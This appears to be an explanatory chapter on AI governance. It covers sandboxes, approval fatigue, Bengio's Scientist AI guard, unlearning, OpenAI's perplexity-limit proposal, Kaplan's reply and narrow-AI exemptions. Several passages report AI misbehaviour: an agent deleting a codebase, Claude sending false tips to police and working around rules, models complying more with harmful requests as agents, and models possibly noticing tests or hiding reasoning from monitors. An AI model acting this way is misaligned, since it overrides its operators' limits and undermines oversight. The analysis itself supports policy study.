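The laws now in force mostly decide who has duties. Researchers have also looked for ways to limit what a system can do, and some of these target a single property. In the Singapore Consensus, the research priorities from the 2026 meeting in Singapore, Bengio and colleagues suggest "sandboxing" to limit autonomy, "machine unlearning" to limit generality, and "intelligence-bounded systems" to limit capability. They acknowledge that such methods aren't always reliable, or competitive with unrestricted systems in practice.

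### Autonomy: sandboxes, approvals and rules

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent works on copies and can reach only what people have connected to it. In support of sandboxes, Bengio and colleagues cite incidents such as one in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. In a sandbox, it would have deleted only a copy. But many jobs require access to real systems. An agent that pays invoices has to reach the bank, so a sandbox can't isolate it completely.

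The usual way to guard a gap in an agent's restrictions is to have a person approve each action that uses it. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer spends two and a half hours a day on them, and most reviewers will start approving requests without checking them long before that. Experienced users of Claude Code often turn approvals off altogether. Asking only about dangerous actions saves time, but somebody has to list them in advance, and Anthropic's list for Claude didn't include false tips to the police.

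Removing the approvals may also change how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that a language model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. A developer who has tested only the chatbot therefore doesn't know how safe the agent is.

Microsoft wants the model itself to respect the limits. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a September draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement prohibits almost exactly what Claude did in the incidents that Anthropic called "persistence". Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. The weakness of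 a code of conduct is that, unlike a sandbox, it works only if training makes the model follow it.

### A system that predicts but doesn't pursue goals

Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the Singapore meeting, has a more radical proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly capable and general but have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system would give a probability instead of a confident guess.

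The Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but Karnofsky's tool looked for the best action and displayed it, while the Scientist AI would only estimate what is true or what would happen. Somebody could still turn it into an agent with a short program that lists a hundred possible actions, gets the Scientist AI's estimate of how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The combined system would behave as if it had a goal, even though the Scientist AI hadn't acquired one. Safety would then depend on limiting access, by controlling who can connect such a program.

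Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to guard ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Some versions might come with a mathematical bound on the error.

Even if a guard estimates risk perfectly, someone still has to choose how much risk to allow. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, and a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day. If every action is just under the limit, about five violations a day will get through. A stricter limit reduces that number but blocks more harmless work, and people may switch the guard off if the blocking annoys them enough.

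### Generality: leaving things out

The most direct way to limit generality is to build a system for one job, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. But companies mostly prefer to train one broad model, and a specialised system can still be dangerous at its one job. The drug-discovery model, for example, generated poisons.

Developers who want a broad model can try to remove its most dangerous knowledge through machine unlearning. They train the finished model further so that it performs badly on a subject such as dangerous biology but keeps its other abilities. The knowledge tends to come back. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by someone who wants to undo them.

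Leaving the hazardous text out of the training data works better. One experiment they cite filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The model was over ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a user can delete any filter outside the model.

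Moonshot, a Chinese lab, tried something similar with hacking. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the lab had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

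This is probably because hacking depends so much on general programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program, and a model that has learned to fix software already has most of the skill needed. Making a particular pathogen may depend more on specific facts that a developer can leave out of the training data. This explanation is a guess, and Bengio and colleagues write that nobody yet understands which capabilities data filtering works for.

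Calling any of this a limit on generality also overstates it a little. A model that knows nothing about viruses but can still do tax returns, translation and physics is a general-purpose model with a gap. That gap may be very valuable, but it limits the model's capability in one subject and barely reduces its breadth.

### Capability: a limit on prediction

Bengio and colleagues use "intelligence-bounded systems" to mean systems no more capable than a job requires. People often ask chatbots for simple facts or summaries, and a weak model is good enough for that. However, someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and put them to a model that seems safe on each one.

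In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a larger version of the idea, a ceiling for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested on 22 November that developers measure their models by perplexity and agree on limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want perplexity used alongside other evaluations.

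Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would give the same perplexity. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

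According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, measured on unpublished code from inside OpenAI. Models below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects the next such advances between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* adds that nobody has said who would verify that a developer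 had reached the limit.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, the measure that laws use. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing, and a better model has lower perplexity however little computing its training took. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report). Those models fall below the threshold in California's and New York's laws for the most advanced models.

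### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measurements, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家 gives the figures:

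| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also barely distinguishes three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem when he listed step-by-step reasoning among the things that improve a model without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only loss would have seen very little progress in that time.

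Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure very easily. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a company can change how it trains its model in a way that raises the loss without making the model weaker. For example, it might hold some code back from pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. Even without gaming, losses are hard to compare between companies because each has its own test data and way of dividing text into tokens.

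Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the related worry that labs could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

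Anthropic's tests of its own models give the third objection some support. On an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. If larger models really do behave better, a rule that pushed companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning could make behaviour worse. But Kaplan warns that the larger models may be better at noticing when they are being tested, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

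### What a perplexity limit would miss about autonomy

Developers can calculate perplexity before anyone gives the model a tool. A chatbot, an agent that asks permission for every step and an agent that runs all night unsupervised can all contain the same pretrained model, so they can have the same perplexity. Perplexity doesn't measure what the model can access, how long it runs or whether anybody can stop it.

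A limit on perplexity also misses much of the *ability* to work alone. Companies teach models to use tools and finish long jobs mainly in the second stage of training, after the loss has stopped changing, so a company could still turn a permitted model into a far better agent.

Pachocki's plan does include oversight, however, because it would lift the limit only if people can monitor what models do. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. A falling loss may therefore be a useful warning that models are becoming harder to supervise, even if it doesn't measure how much independence people give them.

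Kaplan would rather track several things at once: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies, and requiring a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Of these measures, only the waiting period directly limits permitted autonomy or access. It restricts what the company may do with the model without changing the model's capabilities.

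### Autonomy in the companies' own frameworks

The leading companies' policies tie safeguards to what their models can do, and the word "autonomy" has become less prominent in them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks. The April 2025 version instead tracks AI self-improvement, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of subjects for further research, without fixed thresholds.

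Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. The September 2025 version has thresholds for speeding up or automating AI research, and a more exploratory one for models stealthy enough to undermine human control.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's time-horizon estimates had passed that range by early 2026. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers autonomy mainly under automated research and misalignment.

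These changes are mostly sensible, because "autonomy" alone doesn't identify a harm. Even a robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy. But the thresholds concern what a model *could* do unaided. The company considers how much independence it actually gives its agents later, when it chooses safeguards, so a reader who wants to know whether anyone approves an agent's actions has to look in the section on safeguards.

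### Aguirre's rule: avoid all three together

If each limit leaves a gap, another approach is to allow systems with any one or two of the properties but restrict those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, whose definition of AGI requires all three, proposes rules that get stricter with each property a system is strong in. Developers of systems strong in all three would face the heaviest requirements and strict liability, which means they would pay for harm their systems caused even if they hadn't been careless.

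He would add a hard cap on computing power to those rules, for example 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training counts too, which closes a loophole. Specially designed chips could help enforce the cap by reporting who is running what, where and how much. But a cap that high wouldn't restrict most of the Claude models of 2026, which used less than a tenth of the computing power it allows, so only the rules about the three properties would limit systems like those.

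Limiting one property at a time is difficult because some properties are much easier to add back than others. Making a weak model strong takes a huge training run, and restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes some skill, but turning a capable chatbot into an agent takes only a fairly short program. A model that is strong in generality and capability but low in autonomy could therefore be made strong in all three in an afternoon, at least if anyone can download it. A regulator would have to rate it by what its users could easily turn it into, as well as by how its developer sells it.

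The rule also targets loss of control more than misuse. The model that proposed poisons was strong in at most one property, so it would face fairly light restrictions unless other rules covered its purpose.

### Exempting narrow AI

People who propose halting the development of superintelligence usually try to spare narrow AI, because few people want to give up better medicines or safer cars. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, which would leave specialised systems untouched. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a month later would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but an international body could grant exceptions in fields it judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

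An exemption for "narrow AI" needs a test for what is narrow, and most of the obvious ones let through something they shouldn't.

| Test for "narrow" | What would pass |
|---|---|
| The developer sells it for a single purpose | A refund agent built on a general-purpose model |
| It does one kind of thing | ChatGPT, which IBM classed as narrow in 2023 because it only chats |
| People have to adapt it to each new use | Any current language model, according to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* |
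| Training took little computing power | An efficiently trained general-purpose model |
| It performs well on only a few of many varied tasks | A specialist in AI research; one part of a larger collection |

People have used the second and third tests as definitions of "narrow AI" in the past few years, so if a treaty exempted "narrow AI" without defining it, a company could quote a respectable source to show that its largest language model was exempt. Conversely, officials who came to see all neural networks as a step towards superintelligence might refuse to exempt a program that only reads X-rays.

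The last test is the best of the five because it measures what the system can do. The regulator would have to choose the tasks, set a standard for doing each one well, test the system with its tools connected, and check how much retraining it takes to widen the system's range. Even then, a system that only designs better AI would pass, although a halt on superintelligence has more reason to cover that system than any other. The exemption would have to explicitly exclude systems that do AI research, whatever their range.

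Collections of systems are harder to regulate. Suppose a company builds 50 narrow systems that each do two kinds of work, and a simple program that sends every request to the right one. Each system passes the test, but the customer gets something that does 100 kinds of work, much like Drexler's collection of services. To catch this, the rule could treat programs as one system if work passes between them without a person relaying it. A hospital with an X-ray reader and a separate appointment scheduler would keep its exemption as long as staff moved the results from one to the other. If the hospital connected them, the regulator would have to test the combination. It would probably find that the combination was still narrow, but it would find that the company's 50 connected systems were not.

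A company could get around even this rule by hiring a clerk to click "forward" between the systems without making any decisions. A regulator deciding whether the collection was narrow would then end up asking how much the clerk really controlled, which is a question about autonomy.
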